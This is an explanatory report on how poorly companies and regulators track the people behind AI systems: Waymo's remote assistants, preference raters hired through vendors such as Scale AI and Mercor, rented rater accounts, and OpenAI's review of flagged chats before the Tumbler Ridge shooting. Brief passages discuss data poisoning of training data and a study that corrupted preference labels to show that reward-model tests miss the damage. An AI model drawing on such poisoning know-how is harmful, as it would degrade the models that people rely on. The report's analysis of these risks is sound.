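| Measure | What the DMV receives | What the company must keep |
|---|---|---|
| Size | How the company decides how many agents it needs, but no number | Current list of certified agents |
| Location | Nothing | Jurisdiction of each agent's licence |
| Training | Training process and changes to the course | Each agent's certifications |
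| Turnover | Nothing | Nothing specific |
| Workload | Method of assigning requests, triggers, response times | Nothing specific |

A company that has to keep a list of certified agents can count its remote assistants at any time, even if a vendor employs them, and can estimate from their licences how many work abroad. With such a list, Waymo's safety chief would have had little excuse for not knowing how many assistants were overseas. A company that saves old copies can also compare them to calculate turnover. But the DMV doesn't routinely receive the list.

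The public sees much less. Companies must publish a plan that tells first responders how to deal with their vehicles. The plan has to describe the roles, services and hours of remote support staff, but it doesn't have to say how many there are.

The DMV's new data reports would also miss most of the stops during the blackout. Companies must report "vehicle immobilizations", but the definition covers only cars that someone has to retrieve or drive away. At most about 63 of the 1,593 stops would qualify. In the other 1,530 or so, the car eventually drove on. These include the stops where cars were waiting for a remote assistant, so they are better evidence of understaffing.

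The CPUC does collect data on those longer stops, but Waymo claims confidentiality for its regular reports, and San Francisco can't see the details. SFMTA has asked the commission to reject such claims and to make disaster planning an early priority. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed decision from September, instead covers matters such as airports and permit reinstatement. It doesn't address remote staffing, although the wider proceeding remains open. The city wants the number, location and duration of stops to be public. Duration would be especially useful because it would show whether Waymo's cars are waiting longer for help as the fleet grows.

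## Preference rating bought through contractors

Waymo can count its remote assistants because they log in to its software. People who rate chatbot answers often log in to a vendor's website instead. The AI developer receives the finished ratings, and even the vendor may be unsure who produced them.

### From the developer to the rater

One of the largest of these websites is Outlier, which belongs to Scale AI, a data company in San Francisco. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, an October 2026 announcement by an Austrian privacy group, names Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among Scale AI's customers. An order for ratings goes through roughly these steps:

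1. The developer tells Scale AI what work it wants and what qualifications the raters should have.
2. Scale AI sets up a project and assigns people from Outlier to it.
3. The raters, who are independent contractors, write prompts or rank answers, and Outlier pays them by the task.
4. Reviewers check the work and remove anything they consider spam.
5. The developer receives what is left. If several raters judged the same answer, someone merges their judgments, a step that *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) includes in its outline of the method.

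The file the developer ends up with may not show how many people worked on the project or how often they disagreed. The table shows who probably holds which information, but the developer's column is partly guesswork because contracts between developers and vendors are rarely public.

| Information | AI developer | Scale AI | Rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | No sign of individual records | Identity document, face scan | Whether the account is really theirs |
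| Location | Countries or languages it ordered | Registered country, IP address | Where they actually are |
| Hours | Time or tasks on the invoice | Activity on Outlier | Unpaid waiting, work for other firms |
| Pay | Price it pays Scale AI | Payments to each account, tax details | Any share that goes to the account's owner |
| Leaving date | No sign of one | Last task or date of suspension | Whether they mean to come back |

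The entries in Scale AI's column are better supported. DeleteMe, a company that removes personal data from the internet, lists completed tasks, IP addresses, and bank and tax details among the data collected by Outlier, Scale AI's platform.

Google's raters have more conventional employers. GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm owned by Hitachi, employs many of them, and other staffing companies employ the rest, according to HR Grapevine's *Google AI contractors fired amid work conditions dispute* (2025). These companies' payrolls should show when people start and leave, but nobody has a total unless Google adds up the figures. Google's own staff numbers don't help either, because contract workers have outnumbered employees at its parent company, Alphabet, since 2018 (Fortune, 2025).

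Surge AI and Mercor sell similar work. The fullest account of Mercor from a worker's side is 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026). A writer it calls Katya answered a LinkedIn advert from the recruiter Crossing Hurdles, which led her to Mercor. An AI interviewed her. She signed a contract, agreed to a background check and installed monitoring software on her computer, so Mercor knew a good deal about her.

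Katya knew much less about the work. Managers referred to the AI developer only as "the client" and never told her what the project was for. This secrecy protects the developer's plans, but it also means a rater who sees something wrong can't report it to the developer. Researchers surveying raters about their training and hours also couldn't sort the answers by AI company.

### Why raters are hard to count

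The project stopped two days after Katya started, and a manager cancelled it a few days later. Several hundred people had been working on it. Mercor soon offered her another job, grading chatbot conversations. The induction call was 45 minutes after she signed.

It is hard to say whether Katya left, because she did no work for a while but Mercor still had her details and wanted her back. A vendor could count a rater as having left after 30 days without completing a task, or after 180. Suppose a platform averages 1,000 active raters, and during a year 600 of them complete no tasks for at least 30 days. If 450 of those return before day 180, annual turnover is 60% under the first definition and 15% under the second.

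Suspensions complicate this further. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes an Outlier worker who said the company suspended his account over a policy breach before paying him the $20 to $30 he had earned. He might appear in the records as someone who left, a fraudster or an inactive member. Ettinger's *AI firm fires 1,000 contractors—sparking fears of looming bubble burst* reports that when Scale AI cut off more than 1,000 contractors in a single day, a spokesperson said this "was not a layoff" and didn't affect full-time staff. A turnover figure that covered only employees would leave out all of these contractors.

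Headcounts have the same problem. noyb says Outlier has more than 900,000 workers, while Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Outlier's figure probably includes everyone with an account, many of whom may not have worked for months, so Outlier isn't necessarily 30 times as big as Mercor.

Totals from different vendors also overlap, because a contractor can sign up with several. If three vendors each have 1,000 raters and every rater works for two of them, there are 1,500 people, not 3,000. A vendor may not know a rater's full workload either. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes people with full-time jobs who train AI in their off-hours. A vendor that sees someone work three hours in an evening can't tell whether they have already worked eight hours elsewhere. It may not pay for all the time that raters spend on its own projects. Workers in AWU-CWA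 and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on American data workers, complain about unpaid training and time spent waiting for tasks.

### Rented accounts

Outlier pays less in poorer countries, so a Canadian account is worth more than an Indian one, and this difference has created a black market in accounts. Reporters went undercover to test that market for AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*.

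In the first test, the reporters posed as a Spanish resident in a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members. A man with a Kenyan phone number wanted to use their Spanish number and identity papers to open an Outlier account. He said he got ten accounts a day this way. He used a residential proxy to appear to be in Spain. This routes internet traffic through an ordinary home connection and is harder to detect than a VPN. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for photo identification. They also paid another member $100 for a ready-made account but never received it.

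For the second test, they posed as a Romanian with an account to rent and offered workers 40% of its earnings. They spoke to six people from Kenya. One showed them a Canadian account he had used the week before and said its owner gave him half the earnings. Another sent the address of the Italian proxy he worked through. A third, who claimed to manage a team, complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

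Six conversations can't show how common this is, and people selling their services have reason to exaggerate. The trade does extend beyond one WhatsApp group. Briefly's *AI training is booming*, a summary of a Business Insider investigation, reports at least 100 Facebook groups offering real or fake accounts. The 40 blocked accounts suggest that Outlier catches some of the fraud, but also that its number of accounts can be far from the number of people using them.

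AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be sure that the people who sign up are the ones who do the work. The company didn't answer directly. It said that every contributor must pass identity verification before starting, and that it monitors behaviour in real time and deactivates fraudulent accounts.

An identity check at sign-up proves that the account has a real owner, but not that the owner is the person doing the work a month later. Repeated face scans would make it harder to rent out accounts, but an owner who receives half the earnings has a good reason to take the scans.

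The Kenyan workers may still do good work, and one of them said that is how he keeps his accounts. But a developer that ordered ratings from Canadians would be wrong about whose preferences it was training on, and the vendor's location records would be wrong too.

### Raters who use AI

Even the intended worker may use a chatbot to do the task. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) published the first well-known estimate of how often this happens in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise text. Using keystrokes and a classifier trained to spot AI-written summaries, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. A follow-up the same year, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023),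 put the rate at around 30%. Asking people not to use AI and making it harder to paste text cut the rate by about half.

Those studies are more than three years old. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people on two platforms about drones in July and August 2025, and recorded their typing and pasting. They found signs of AI use in fewer than 10% of responses on Prolific, a platform popular with academics, and in more than 80% on Mechanical Turk. When they asked a group of 50 on Prolific to avoid AI, they found no signs of it. They could not confirm who had used AI, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap between the platforms is too big to dismiss. Developers would want to know where a vendor recruits.

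Researchers who buy this kind of work often don't notice. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had seen AI-written ones. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that some of the others had simply missed them. (Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.)

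All four studies looked at writing tasks, and none measured paid raters working for AI labs. The rate among raters could be lower, because vendors monitor them and the pay can be good. It would also be harder to measure, because a rater who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better submits only a click on A or B, with no writing style that could reveal the chatbot's involvement. Many developers deliberately use AI models to generate feedback, and that can work well. But in this case a developer would pay for human judgment, receive another model's judgment, and treat it as an independent check.

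### Spam in a Google project

Scale AI's work for Google shows how a vendor can lose track of its raters. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises reporting by Inc. magazine, which quoted internal documents and former contractors. Between March 2023 and April 2024, a programme called Bulba Experts was supposed to supply Google with specialists, but contributors flooded it with gibberish, false information and text from ChatGPT.

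According to the former contractors, nobody checked whether people had the degrees Google had asked for. One manager said Scale AI's allocation team "dumped 800 spammers" on his group at once. Some people Scale AI had removed came back by using a VPN. Supervisors were advised to screen submissions with ZeroGPT, an AI detector, and staff were told in memos to refuse or remove contributors from countries including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela.

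The country bans may have made Scale AI's location data less accurate by leading workers to use accounts registered in other countries. Remotasks, its other labour platform, left Kenya in March 2024. The Kenyans who later spoke to AlgorithmWatch were still doing Scale AI's work, but from accounts registered in Canada and Italy.

Scale AI replied that Inc.'s story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before delivery. The former manager said there weren't enough people to catch everyone, but he was describing the work contractors submitted, and Scale AI could still have removed most of the spam before delivery.

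Landymore's account gives no sign that Google knew about the problem at the time. Google might have noticed if a lot of spam had reached it. But if Scale AI's filters worked as well as the company says, Google would have seen acceptable data and had no reason to suspect problems in the workforce behind it. In an academic example of how much filtering can hide, *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how well people and models work out whom "they" refers to, had to discard the answers of 23 of its 41 crowdworkers because of inattention and poor work. A client who received only the cleaned data would have seen 18 workers and a higher price.

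Scale AI kept records on individual workers and unintentionally left some of those records public for a while. Business Insider found 85 Scale AI project documents on Google Docs, open to anyone with the link. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, some labelled workers "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating", and others showed that Scale AI had banned some people by mistake.

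### Dismissals at GlobalLogic and xAI

In August 2025 more than 200 people who rated Google's AI products lost their jobs, most of them at GlobalLogic. Goreja (2025), citing a WIRED report, writes that many blamed the layoffs on their complaints about pay and conditions, while some feared they had trained the AI that replaced them. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* explains that the group included "super raters", whom GlobalLogic had brought in from 2023 to work on products like Gemini.

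Google had plenty of warning of a dispute. Fortune covered a February 2025 labour complaint that GlobalLogic had illegally silenced raters. Ricardo Levario, who led a team of super raters, said GlobalLogic had restricted the use of its online social spaces after he circulated a union survey about pay. Google must also have noticed the cut, since it was buying the work. It's much less clear whether Google knew who was leaving and why, which GlobalLogic would have in its personnel files.

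Google says raters are "employed by our suppliers". It also told the Guardian, in a statement Casilli reproduces in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, that their ratings help measure how well its systems work but don't directly affect its models. Even if that is right, the raters still matter for oversight, because a company that uses ratings to compare a new version with the old one can release a worse model if the ratings are bad, without ever training on them.

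Calculating a turnover rate from the 200 departures requires the size of the team, since they would be 10% of 2,000 raters but 40% of 500. The reasons for leaving also matter, because resignations over working conditions indicate a different problem from departures at the end of a project.

A month later xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, dismissed at least 500 of the people who trained its chatbot Grok. xAI ran this team itself rather than through a vendor. The team fell from 1,500 people to about 1,000, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*. That is 40% turnover in one evening, measured against the average of the two totals.

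xAI obviously knew whom it was dismissing and when. Outsiders found out because Business Insider saw the messages to staff, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators* (2025). So the figures were recorded and consolidated, and xAI just hadn't disclosed them. Direct employment solves the problem of the missing vendor data, but it does nothing for the public.

Even here, the date workers left is ambiguous. According to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*, xAI told workers on 12 September that it was cutting their jobs but would pay them until their contracts ended on 30 November. On 1 October, about 1,500 people would have been on the payroll, but about 1,000 would have been rating answers.

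The cuts affected generalists, and xAI said it would increase its team of specialist tutors tenfold. In June, Miller (2026) reported in *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure* that xAI had paused that hiring. The number of specialists it had added by then isn't public.

### The complaints of October 2026

On 27 October 2026, noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI on behalf of individual Outlier workers, with data protection authorities in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. The complaints concern how much Scale AI records about its raters.

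Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), relaying Reuters, says up to 19 trackers monitor people as they work, logging keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a Paris-based research group, found that someone could turn these logs into a video of a whole work session. According to the complaints, workers must also repeatedly submit identity documents and videos of their faces to the company Persona, without explanation. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) adds that the workers asked Scale AI for their own data and, noyb says, got no answer. Scale AI calls the claims unfounded and says it discloses its practices and obtains consent. No regulator has ruled yet.

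If the description of the trackers is accurate, Scale AI could calculate handling times to within a few seconds for everyone on Outlier. It would have better workload data than Meta had on the moderators in Nairobi. It is unclear whether its clients ever see a summary. The complaints name Meta, OpenAI and xAI as clients, but noyb filed them only against Scale AI.

This kind of tracking is presumably part of what Outlier means by monitoring behaviour in real time, and it may well catch people who rent accounts. But a developer that wants to know how many raters it has and how long they stay needs only monthly totals, not anyone's keystrokes.

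### Whether quality scores are enough

A developer might reasonably reply that it doesn't need to know any of this, because if the data it buys pass its tests, it doesn't matter whether they came from 50 people or 5,000. Vendors test raters with questions that have known answers and compare raters with one another. Large clients usually also require suppliers to sign a code of conduct.

The reply is strongest for tasks with a checkable answer. If a contractor writes a program that passes a good set of tests, their location and experience hardly matter to the buyer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that a developer can do little about poor labels once the data arrive, so it isn't practical to leave checking until then. The paper recommends monitoring annotators and paying them by performance, because otherwise they will drift towards random, low-effort answers. Scores are good for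 catching people who click at random.

Approval rates are worse at catching people who submit plausible work that isn't theirs. In Xu and Malkin's study, more than 80% of the Mechanical Turk workers seemed to be using AI, although every participant had an approval rate above 98% from previous clients. Veselovsky and colleagues describe AI-assisted answers as "high-quality but homogeneous", and an approval rate reflects only the quality.

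Agreement tests have a more basic flaw, which is that they reward raters for making the same mistakes. Suppose there are two teams, and everyone on both picks the answer that users would like less in 20% of comparisons. On the first team the mistakes are independent. Two raters agree

0.8² + 0.2² = 68%

of the time, and a majority vote of three is wrong in about 10% of cases. On the second team everyone makes the same mistakes, perhaps because the instructions led them all to favour longer answers. They always agree, and the vote is wrong in 20% of cases. An agreement test would prefer the second team, although its merged ratings contain twice as many errors. Going from three raters to five would lower the first team's error rate to about 6% and wouldn't help the second at all.

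Real teams are somewhere in between. Raters who share a background, an instruction manual or a favourite chatbot will be closer to the second team, as will three accounts that one person controls. If those accounts receive the same comparison, the developer sees perfect agreement but has paid three times for one person's opinion. Test questions may not expose a shared mistake either, because the people who wrote the instructions may also have written the expected answers.

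The number of raters matters even if every rating is honest and careful. Suppose 40% of a chatbot's users prefer short answers and the vendor picks raters at random from those users. With 500 raters, the share who prefer short answers will typically be off by about 2 percentage points. With 20 raters, it will typically be off by about 11 points, no matter how many comparisons each completes. If the 500 raters are really 50 people with ten accounts each, the typical error is about 7 points. A reliable headcount would reveal this problem, which can't be detected from quality scores for individual ratings.

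Testing the reward model later may not reveal bad ratings either. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models of various sizes on deliberately corrupted labels. Corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels halved the reward signal but hardly changed the results of the usual test, which checks whether the model picks the better of two answers.

For example, if raters prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, the standard formula puts A about 2.2 points ahead. If one label in six is flipped at random, raters appear to prefer A only 77% of the time, and the lead shrinks to about 1.2 points. A still wins, so the test result is the same, but the language model is pushed towards A only about half as strongly.

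Asking raters to confirm their choices may not help much. In another of Wu's experiments, people chose between two texts, and Wu then secretly swapped their choice for the text they had rejected. People failed to notice the swap 91% of the time.

Supplier codes cover how vendors treat workers, which quality scores don't measure. But a code works only if auditors can find the workers, and a Kenyan working through a Canadian account won't volunteer for an interview.

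Scores also stop being useful when the client changes vendors. In June 2025, days after Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, OpenAI began phasing out its work with the company, according to *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025). Scale AI had done only a small fraction of OpenAI's data work, and its raters may have performed well. Some of them probably signed up with OpenAI's other vendors, where they would count as new recruits. Unless the vendors compare names, OpenAI can't tell how many experienced raters it lost.

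## What AI developers have published about their raters

Between 2020 and 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic described the people who rated their early models in some detail, including how many there were and how often they agreed. Both have published much less about the raters of their later models.

### The early papers

OpenAI started with a team of raters it could easily count. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), its researchers hired and trained their own raters and built a website that gave each one a separate profile and could send ratings straight to a central database. The paper includes a demographic survey of 21 of the raters.

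OpenAI hired "about 40 contractors" for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, through Scale AI and Upwork, a freelance marketplace, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022). In screening tests, OpenAI generally wanted candidates to agree with its own researchers 75% of the time when flagging sensitive text and ranking model answers, and to score 6 out of 7 on written replies to delicate prompts.

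Nineteen contractors answered a voluntary survey. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% and Americans 17%. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a degree. The survey asked about nationality and ethnicity, not where people lived. *Decoding Alignment* mistakenly describes 53% of the raters as based in South-East Asia; that figure is the share of respondents who gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian.

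The contractors, who had passed a screening test, agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. A second group, hired from the same vendors without the test, agreed 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time. The higher agreement among unscreened raters is a reason to doubt that agreement measures quality.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested how much the choice of raters mattered. They split the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on the rankings of four groups and used them to predict the choices of the fifth. The models were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the raters they were trained on. Replacing a few raters with others from the same pool would probably have changed little. The test doesn't show what would happen if OpenAI moved to a vendor that recruited very different people.

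For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022), Anthropic recruited American workers on Mechanical Turk and later added others from Upwork. The researchers mostly let raters decide what counted as helpful or harmful, and chose whom to keep based on the quality of their writing rather than their ratings. Raters and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Raters also often preferred answers with broken web links.

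### How few people did most of the rating

When Anthropic chose its regular raters, roughly 20 people had supplied about 80% of the data. OpenAI's *WebGPT* (2021), about a model that answered questions by browsing the web, describes a similar concentration. OpenAI had 56 contractors on that project, and the top five provided around half of the data. (Comparisons took them about ten minutes each, far longer than a moderator typically spends on a post.)

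A headcount overstates the variety of opinion in such a team. A better measure is the effective number of raters, which is the number of equally busy people whose average opinion would be just as vulnerable to the luck of who was hired:

effective number = 1 / (sum of the squares of each rater's share of the data)

If Anthropic's 20 busiest raters supplied 4% of the data each, their squared shares add up to 20 × 0.04² = 0.032. The effective number of raters is then at most 1 / 0.032, or about 31, no matter how many people supplied the other 20%. For *WebGPT*, the effective number is at most 18, out of 56 raters.

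In the earlier example, where 40% of users prefer short answers, an effective number of 31 means that the raters' average would typically be off by about 9 percentage points. Anthropic could have added 200 occasional raters without noticeably reducing that error if the same 20 people still did 80% of the work. A developer that wants to know whose preferences it is training on therefore needs each person's share of the ratings as well as the headcount.

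### What developers publish now

*Decoding Alignment* found no comparable information for GPT-4 or the work that followed it. More recent OpenAI documents are also vague. OpenAI's EU summary of the training data for GPT-5.5 lists "human-generated text" alongside synthetic (model-produced) data, and its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* refers to material from "human trainers and researchers". Neither phrase indicates even roughly how many people did the work.

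Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4, a document that describes a model and its safety tests, mentions "data-labeling services and paid contractors". Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) collected this and related statements for its *Anthropic Transparency Report*. The table compares these statements with the two papers from 2022.

| Measure | InstructGPT, 2022 | Anthropic, 2022 | Claude 4 statements, 2025 |
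|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About 40 | About 20 people supplied 80% of early data | Nothing |
| Location | Nationality of survey respondents | United States, for Mechanical Turk workers | Nothing |
| Training | Onboarding, written instructions, shared chat room | Mostly left to raters' own judgement | Nothing |
| Turnover | Nothing | A remark that the pool changed, but no rate | Nothing |
| Workload | Size of the datasets | Size of the datasets | Wellbeing standards for vendors, but no figures |

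Even the detailed papers omitted turnover. They described experiments, and readers needed to know about the raters to judge the results. A system card for a commercial product has a different purpose, so the loss of detail doesn't necessarily mean that anyone decided to hide the workforce.

Google has also said little. According to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, the company said Gemini 2.5's training data included human preference data. Asked which methods it used to acquire data, Google said it used "most of these industry methods".

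### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

These reports are part of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton have published since 2023. The index gives developers one point for each of 100 pieces of information they make public.

For the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked companies to report on their own practices. Seven did, and the researchers compiled reports for six others, including Anthropic. Two people scored each item independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then challenge their scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

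In its first edition (2023), *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* had seven indicators on data labour. They covered whether a developer used human labour, who employed the workers, where they were, their wages, their protections, their instructions, and the outside firms involved. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, 2024) kept all seven. The 2025 edition has three, which cover the sources of human-generated data, the instructions, and the workers' pay, location and protections.

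| Edition | Developers | Average score | Results on data labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | All opaque |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Several said they used no human labour, but the topic remained opaque overall |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | Average of 31% on 12 data acquisition indicators, including the three on human data |

The fall from 58 to 41 is a poor measure of growing secrecy, because the researchers kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, made several others stricter, and scored a different set of companies. In 2025 they combined raters' wages, protections and location into one point, so a developer that published wages and protections but not location could have earned two points in 2024 and none in 2025. Anthropic missed that point despite publishing what CRFM called "significant information" about protections.

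But some companies became less open. Meta lost the point it had earned for publishing the instructions it gives to people who create data. The share of companies that agreed to submit reports also fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

Anthropic scored zero on all three human data indicators in 2025. Mistral, Midjourney and xAI scored zero on the entire group of 12 indicators that includes those three. Of the 12 points available, OpenAI earned one, DeepSeek and Alibaba two each, Google and Meta four each, and IBM all 12.

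But we would learn little about the shape of the workforce even from a perfect score. The labour practices indicator requires the name of any country with at least 25% of the workers, and none of the three indicators covers headcount, turnover or workload. CRFM's example of a good answer describes an internal team in the United States paid $20 an hour and a vendor's workers in Kenya paid 15,000 shillings a month, but doesn't include the number of people in either group.

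The index has not yet scored any models released in 2026, so it can't show whether their system cards are more informative.

### What can be inferred from silence

A developer's failure to disclose something is weak evidence that the developer doesn't know it. The clearest example is xAI, which scored zero on every data acquisition indicator even though it ran its own team of raters and could easily count them.

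If a developer doesn't publish how many raters it has, that is only weak evidence that it doesn't know. Suppose that half of 100 developers know the number, and that one in ten of those publishes it. Of the 95 that don't publish, 50 don't know the number and 45 do. Learning that a developer hasn't published therefore raises the probability that it doesn't know from 50% to only about 53%. The evidence would be much stronger if most developers that knew the number published it, but evidently they don't.

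CRFM awards the index's point for labour practices to any developer that discloses it is "not aware" of them. This rule helps separate developers that can't answer from those that won't. But a developer that knows nothing about its raters can earn the same point as one that publishes their pay and location, so readers have to check the answer as well as the score.

Companies sometimes admit that they don't know something. IBM and Writer, which sell models to businesses, said they lacked information about how customers used their models. Anthropic didn't get the point for labour practices, so CRFM evidently found neither an adequate description of those practices nor an admission that Anthropic didn't know.

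Anthropic told CRFM that its human-generated data came from internal teams and "a variety of third party data generation vendors", and that further details were proprietary. Anthropic must know which vendors it pays, so it is withholding their names, but it may not know how many people those vendors use.

### The reasons developers give

Anthropic cited competitive advantage and intellectual property for 27 of the 100 indicators. This is a reasonable argument for keeping detailed rating instructions private, since they could help a rival copy Claude's behavior, but a weaker one for keeping staffing figures private. A rival might learn something from a sudden doubling of the number of medical raters, but very little from last year's total or an annual turnover rate.

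Google withholds details of its training data partly because of the risk of data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the data a model learns from. A saboteur who knew which vendor supplied Gemini's ratings could try to get a job there, but the press has already named GlobalLogic. Knowing whether Google has 2,000 raters or 3,000 would be almost no help to a saboteur.

Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage developers from describing their training data. That concern hardly applies to ratings, because developers commission and pay for them. Developers seem more likely to worry about criticism of raters' pay and conditions, though they don't give this as a reason for saying little about raters.

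### Synthetic data and AI feedback

A developer might also say little about raters because it depends on them less. In AI feedback, a language model compares two answers, often using written principles, and its choices help train the reward model in place of a rater's. Developers also use models to write example answers, a task people used to do.

Public documents don't show clearly how far this has gone. In its description of GPT-5.5, OpenAI mentions both human-generated and synthetic text but doesn't give the share of either. Anthropic declined to disclose the sources or purposes of its synthetic data. The strongest evidence that a developer can do without its own raters comes from the companies that told the 2024 index they used no human labour.

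Even those companies may depend on raters hired by others. Under CRFM's 2025 definitions, a developer that trains on a ready-made set of preferences is using an existing public dataset rather than having humans create new data. It can truthfully say that it employs no raters even though its model learns from the choices of people another organisation hired years ago. A model that learns from another model's answers can also pick up such preferences.

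Synthetic data can still involve human work. When a model writes two answers and a rater picks the better one, CRFM counts the result as both synthetic and human data. A developer could report that models wrote 95% of its post-training text and still have paid people to judge all of it.

OpenAI and Anthropic still use people for this work, and AI feedback can make each remaining rater more influential. A developer that once bought a million human comparisons might now buy 10,000 and use them to adjust an AI judge that makes the other 990,000. If five people supplied half of the human comparisons, as on *WebGPT*, a preference for long answers shared by those five could affect nearly a million automated judgments. The developer would then have more reason to know who its raters were, even though it needed far fewer of them.

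## Human review of flagged conversations at AI labs

Besides raters, who influence how a chatbot answers, AI labs need people to decide what to do when a user's messages suggest that someone may get hurt. OpenAI has outlined this work, and a school shooting in Canada has brought out details that the company had not volunteered.

### The path of a flagged chat

In April 2026 OpenAI set out roughly the following process for ChatGPT:

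1. Software scans what users write and how their accounts behave. It includes classifiers (models that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists, and tools that match files against known harmful material.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged exchange along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour.
3. The reviewer dismisses the flag, gives it a low priority, finds a violation or asks for a more detailed review. If the violation is serious enough, OpenAI revokes the user's access and tries to close their other accounts. The user can appeal.
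4. If a case shows signs of serious real-world harm, staff investigate further and assess the risk against structured criteria. OpenAI says only "a limited subset of cases" gets this far.
5. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people.

OpenAI handles self-harm cases differently. In August 2025 it said it was not referring them to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may alert the parent after reviewers see signs of acute distress.

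OpenAI didn't give numbers for any of these steps, such as how many chats the software flags in a day or how many of those the reviewers dismiss. It also didn't say how long a low-priority case can wait before someone looks at it again, if anyone does.

Reviewers see only the conversations that software is set to flag. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes how ChatGPT had become much more like a confidant and some users were having disturbing conversations with it. OpenAI didn't see how widespread these conversations were because its investigators were looking for problems like fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. Doubling the number of investigators would have achieved little unless they also changed what they were looking for.

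### The account OpenAI banned in June 2025

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at her former school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. Over several days in June 2025, she had described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting.

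O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that software detected the account and people then reviewed it. The reviewers had to determine whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI decided that she had broken the rules, but that the chats did not show "credible and imminent planning". AJC's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect* (2026) reported that the company's threshold for a referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others.

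Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it found this account only after her name became public. If that is right, human reviewers had only one chance to refer her to the police, in June 2025.

### Who decided not to call the police

In the letter, O'Leary describes the decision as the company's, without saying who made it. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees discussed alerting the police and that management decided against it.

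Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reported a claim by the victims' lawyers that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The plaintiffs in thirty complaints filed in September 2026 also allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy under Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. One of the complaints makes this allegation "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something the plaintiff believes but can't yet prove.

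Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. He said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that public relations played no part. In the remarks Bond quotes, Kwon didn't address whether the investigators had recommended a referral.

British Columbia's lawsuit also alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that the company's leaders did not act. But the province relies on both whistleblowers and the Wall Street Journal's reporting, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). Its complaint is therefore only partly independent evidence.

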